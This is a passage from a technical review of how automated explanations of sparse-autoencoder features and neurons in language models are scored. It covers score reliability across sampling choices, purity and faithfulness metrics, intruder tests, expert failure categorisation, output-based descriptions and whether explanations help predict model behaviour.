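Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. If features differ by a standard deviation of 0.1 and repeated scores of one feature have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is $0.01/(0.01+0.04) = 0.2$. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

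| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

With a new draw of examples, a feature's simulation score was no closer to its old score than to another feature's score, even though the explanations had hardly changed. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations and a detection score of 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

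Something beyond ordinary sampling noise may have contributed. The average simulation score of all Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With 239 features, chance should move such an average by only about 0.02, so each draw probably changed something for all features at once. A common shift can't be the whole explanation, because the ICC could still have been about 0.56 if every feature had kept its position relative to the others. The ten best features in one draw also overlapped with the ten best in another only about as much as chance would predict, and a common shift would not affect that overlap.

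The result may also not carry over fully to simulation as Bills and colleagues defined it. Their scorer predicted an activation for every token, while the instructions printed by van der Ben and colleagues call for one number per text. The correlation is then calculated from far fewer points, which makes it noisier.

Low agreement between corpora is easier to excuse, because a feature that responds to legal English may reasonably score badly on computer code. But the top ten features on each of the two collections of general web text overlapped less than chance would predict.

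Fuzzing scores are unusually sensitive to paraphrase. The spread of the scores and the ICC together imply that rewording an explanation typically moved its fuzzing score by about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for detection. Fuzzing scores were also all close to chance, with averages between 0.53 and 0.57 on Pythia, which leaves little stable difference between features to find, but that alone would not explain the larger shifts. Some of the shift may come from randomness in the scorer, which can't be separated from the effect of rewording because no wording was scored twice on the same texts.

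The researchers then estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores, and included SAE architecture (three types) as a fifth source. Architecture accounted for 0 to 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of score and model, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% and the corpus for 38%. Architecture's small share is a serious problem for comparisons between papers, because many papers use these scores to argue that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another. It is less serious within one careful study, where averaging over many features and draws can reveal a small difference that individual scores obscure.

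Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and reporting the ICC and the overlap of the top features, along with the corpus, the sampling method and the explainer.

### Repeatable is not the same as right

Van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether the scores were *reliable*, meaning that they come out the same each time. They didn't test whether the scores were *valid*, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure. Counting the letters in an explanation would give a reliable score, but it wouldn't show whether the explanation is true.

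Poor reliability does put a limit on validity. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. With an ICC of 0.18 across draws, a single detection score on Pythia could correlate at most 0.42 with the true quality of the explanation. Averaging helps. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average over $k$ draws is

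$$\frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1+(k-1)\cdot \text{ICC}}$$

so detection would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75. Averaging can't rescue a score with an ICC of zero, and it doesn't remove a bias that every draw shares, such as leniency towards explanations that are too broad.

The remaining problem is the saturation that Zhang and colleagues found in captioning. In detection, a scorer has to tell activating texts from random ones, much as τ mostly rewards telling acceptable captions from obvious mismatches. The average detection AUC on Pythia was between 0.61 and 0.69, compared with 0.96 for caption metrics, but this gap doesn't show that detection is further from saturation. The 0.96 measures the metric, whereas the detection AUC measures the explanations, and poor explanations should score low.

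A comparable risk arises among high-scoring explanations. Random texts rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad, so the test may stop distinguishing between explanations once they are good. This is an inference from how the tests work, not a measured result.

Zhang and colleagues' formula suggests a way to measure it. Suppose half of the test texts are inactive and the other half are spread evenly across ten levels of activation. A scorer that separates active from inactive texts perfectly but guesses the level at random would get a τ of 0.55, out of a possible 0.80. If most good explanations clustered around 0.55, that separation would be saturated, and explanations could be distinguished only by the remaining 0.25, which comes from ordering the active texts by level.

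## Two problems captions do not have: incoherent features and causal effects

Every photograph shows something, so when a caption scores badly, a better one is usually possible. A feature, however, may be too incoherent to explain well. If a feature is active on mentions of Socrates, on Los Angeles and on some semicolons, no short explanation will fit most of what activates it, and a low score reflects that incoherence. Features also change what the model writes next, while a photograph has no comparable effect for a caption to describe. An explanation can therefore be right about the inputs that activate a feature and still miss its effect on the output.

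### Whose fault is a low score?

FADE, the framework that purity comes from, scores each pair of feature and explanation in four ways, partly to find out which of the two is to blame. Besides purity, Puri and colleagues measure:

- *Clarity*: whether new texts that a language model writes from the explanation activate the feature more than random texts do.
- *Responsiveness*: whether real texts that fit the explanation activate the feature more than real texts that don't.
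- *Faithfulness*: whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write more about the concept in the explanation.

Clarity and responsiveness are both $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$, so 0 means that the two groups of texts are indistinguishable and 1 that they separate completely. For faithfulness, let $R_k$ be the share of the model's continuations that express the concept when the feature has strength $k$, and $R_0$ the share when it is switched off:

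$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max\big(\max_k R_k - R_0,\ 0\big)}{1-R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature off and in 28% at the best strength, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2.

The four scores are most useful together. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was "belt". Clarity is low because sentences about ordinary belts barely activate the feature, while responsiveness and purity are high because the real texts that activate it do contain the word "belt". In this case, the explanation needs fixing. For another feature, the explanation captured the main concept but purity was low, and Puri and colleagues call that feature clearly polysemantic.

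Low purity alone doesn't show that a feature is incoherent, though. FADE allows a feature to have several unrelated meanings as long as the explanation lists them all, so a longer explanation might have raised the score. Average purity was also higher with GPT-4o as the explainer (0.73) than with Llama 3.2 3B (0.61), so some of the low scores came from weak explanations. Simulation scores are even less useful for identifying incoherent features. The tenth of Llama 3.1 8B neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and lower purity.

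### Finding the odd one out

A more direct approach leaves the explanation out. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a judge five short excerpts, four that activate the feature and one intruder that does not, and ask the judge to pick the intruder. The four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

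The researchers were the human judges, on 56 features of SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the features scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as the people did (a rank correlation of 0.85), though it usually scored them lower.

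A feature near 20% has no pattern that the judge can see, and it would be unfair to blame an explainer for failing to name one. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. Suppose a feature has two equally common, unrelated meanings, and the judge recognises topics but has nothing else to go on. In half of all trials the four activating excerpts split three to one, which leaves two odd ones out, and the judge must guess between them. In the other half only the intruder lacks a partner. The expected accuracy is

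$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1 = 0.75$$

With three equally common meanings, the score is 0.56. So a feature that someone could explain well as "Socrates or Los Angeles" scores about the same as a feature with one rather vague meaning.

Intruder scores don't measure the quality of any particular explanation, but they could make detection or simulation scores easier to interpret. A feature with a high intruder score and a low detection score probably has a bad explanation. Intruder scores call for some caution, though, because the excerpts have marked tokens, as in the fuzzing Chen studied, and the intruder's marks fall on random words. Paulo and Belrose roughly match the number of marks, which removes one of the clues Chen found, but a judge might still spot the intruder because its marked words make no sense.

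### Sorting failures by cause

Kim and colleagues put people back into the process with DECODE, a visual tool in which an expert works through three questions in order:

1. Do two similar features divide one concept arbitrarily? One feature in the study was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a feature of its own. Each explanation looked fine until the expert put the two features side by side.
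2. Does the explanation match the activating excerpts? The expert sees 20 excerpts from across the activation range, explanations by three different models, and three automatic scores for each.
3. If it doesn't match, did the explainer miss a pattern, or is there no pattern to find?

Three experts each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. They labelled some features and pairs of features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

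| Final category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Explainer missed a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Explainer missed a pattern in the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Concept split arbitrarily between features | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these figures, between 84 and 89% of the failures are features without a coherent pattern, and better explainers would not help with them. The exact shares deserve little trust, because the classifier supplied nearly all of the labels. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' own labels had an average F1 across the five categories of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. (The reference set contains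 mostly hard cases, and it is one person's reading rather than ground truth.)

However, the hand labels alone support the same conclusion. Leaving aside the split concepts, the experts attributed 16 of 21, 20 of 29 and 25 of 31 failures to the feature.

Automatic scores did badly at finding incoherent features. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed cutoffs on the scores, the cutoffs classified 58% of the features without a coherent pattern as well explained. A low score can result from an incoherent feature rather than a poor explanation, and a passing score evidently doesn't guarantee that the feature is coherent.

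### Judging the whole set of features

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers should judge the whole set of features together. They want an SAE's features to be *atomic interpretable units*, so that each feature stands for one concept and each concept has one feature. This leads to five requirements: each feature should have a single meaning, no two should duplicate each other, together they should cover all the concepts, none should go unused, and only a few should be active on any one input. The paper offers this standard and ways to test how far an SAE meets it, but not a way to split a bad feature into good ones.

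Their test for single meanings, DAME, gives a judge an explanation and three texts on which the feature has low, medium and high activation. The judge must put them in order, which a guess would do one time in six. Zhang and Wang also group features by *dominance*, the share of all activation on an input that belongs to one feature:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on input $x$. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small, but it means that an average over all features slightly flatters the ones that matter most.

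DAME scores an explanation, so the gap could come from the explainer rather than the features. Zhang and Wang found that the gap remained when they changed the explainer and the judge on six SAEs. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, where they could check each feature without a language model, and dominant features again did worse.

They also found features that activate on different text but have similar effects on the model, so an explanation based only on activating text would treat them as unrelated. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They are rarely active together, but the directions they add to the model's activations have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to prompts where neither feature was active, the model's score for the same next word, "aim", rose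 by 0.56 and 0.61.

### Confident explanations with little causal effect

An *input-based* explanation describes the texts that activate a feature, while an *output-based* one describes how the feature changes what the model writes. The two can differ without either being wrong. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about research by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, describes a Gemma 2 2B feature that activates on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes the words "week", "day", "month" and "year". Together, these suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "election year".

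In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, looking at both what activates the neurons and what causal effects they have. To test what activates them, they took 300 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit each explanation, and the researchers searched a corpus for other text that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on the word "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and the one explained as colours did not activate on "magenta".

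The simulation scores didn't identify the better explanations within this group either. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, but they all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

To test the output side, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the value that it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. In general, with a base prompt $b$, a source prompt $s$ and the neuron's value $z$ on $s$, the test is whether

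$$\text{answer}\big(b \text{ with the neuron set to } z\big) = \text{answer}(s)$$

No single neuron passed the test on any task, including unit conversion, verb tenses and capital cities. So the researchers swapped groups of neurons, starting with the highest-scoring ones whose explanations matched the concept. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as random groups, and they had more effect only for numbers.

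The explanations apparently failed to identify the right neurons because they were inaccurate about inputs, though Huang and colleagues partly agree with the objection that single neurons are the wrong unit. They also selected neurons by directly measuring how well each one's activation tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% on this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This method had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves, but it used only information about inputs.

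### Explaining features by their output

If an explanation should cover a feature's effect on the model's output, the explainer should see evidence of that effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to collect this evidence that take little compute. *Vocabulary projection* multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. *Token change* sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then writes an explanation from the list.

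They compared these explanations with ordinary ones in two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the explanation passes if the first five have the higher average activation. In the output test, the model continues openings such as "I think" while the researchers amplify the feature, and then does the same for two random features. A judge reads the explanation and picks the set of continuations that it matches, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. These are the pass rates for SAE features from the *residual stream*, the running total that Gemma 2 2B's layers add to:

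| Evidence for the explainer | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating excerpts | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Token change | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three together | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| Three separate explanations, joined | 57.7% | 66.9% |

For Gemma, explanations from activating excerpts did better on the input test, those from vocabulary projection did better on the output test, and combining the two kinds of evidence helped on both. For the same kind of features in Llama 3.1 8B, however, explanations from activating excerpts also beat vocabulary projection on the output test, by 71.8% to 64.2%. Puri and colleagues got a result closer to the one for Gemma. Of the four methods they compared, vocabulary projection gave explanations with the highest faithfulness, at 0.29, but the lowest clarity.

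The ten-point gain on the input test is a little surprising, since the added evidence is about outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer explanations give the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature. If so, part of the gain comes from a flaw in the test, which barely penalises an explanation for including invented triggers if it also includes some real ones.

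The output test's two alternatives come from random features, so a vague explanation such as "business" will often be enough to pass, as with random distractors for captions. Producing the alternatives by amplifying features with similar directions would make the test harder.

The researchers sampled 100 features whose explanations passed both tests and compared the explanations from activating excerpts with those from vocabulary projection. The two explanations were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, such as events and time words, and for another 23% the explanation from vocabulary projection was more general. For the remaining 13%, the two had no clear relation. Some features that look incoherent from their inputs may therefore have a clear role in the output, and Kim and colleagues concede that their category for incoherent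 features could include such cases.

Output evidence can even help with "dead" features, which no text in the usual collections activates. Using words from the two output-based methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they sampled, but only 9% of those from the *MLP layers*, which contain the model's neurons. They tried up to 1,600 prompts per feature and counted any activation at all, so the result shows little more than that these features can be active.

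Captioning research on generic captions, absent objects and omissions is about how well a text fits the thing it describes. For features, that covers only the input side. The explanation "elections, funerals and other events" could have perfect precision and recall without mentioning the time words, and no remedy borrowed from captioning would lower its score. The scores may even mislead someone who wants to control the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that Paulo, Mallen and their co-authors found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions.

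### Does an explanation help anyone predict the model?

Some captioning tests measure more directly how useful a caption is. In one, Tang and colleagues had a judge model answer questions about an image from the caption alone. The questions have to depend on the caption, because readers can guess some answers without it, such as the colour of a banana. A fair score would subtract what readers get right with no caption.

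The nearest equivalent for language models is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) builds a large test of this kind with a system called CHIVE, which looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

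In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the frequency by 50 points or more, and no if it changed it by 15 or less. Opus works either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: explanations of the active SAE features, NLA explanations, or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

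None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar with a second target model and when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Lek and colleagues that a judge can pick the right continuation from an NLA explanation nearly every time. But their judge saw only the explanation, while Opus has the whole conversation, so an explanation that conveys only the topic adds nothing. This is like testing whether a caption helps someone who is already looking at the photograph. To be useful here, an explanation has to link a cause to an effect, and the tools' explanations rarely did. The NLA output contained such a link for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

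The result doesn't show that the explanations of individual features are false. The questions in CHIVE are about whole behaviours, and a correct label for one feature may be irrelevant to them. Some of the edits may also be impossible to predict without running them, so nobody knows how much room for improvement there was. Opus was also not allowed to amplify or switch off features, because that would come close to running the experiment.

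Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four cases in which NLA explanations had led researchers to the cause of a strange behaviour, including the Russian answers to English prompts. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the NLA output, and asked for five possible causes. The correct cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case. An NLA could still be useful for showing which of the three guesses is right, but CHIVE tests the choice between plausible causes, and the NLA made no difference there.
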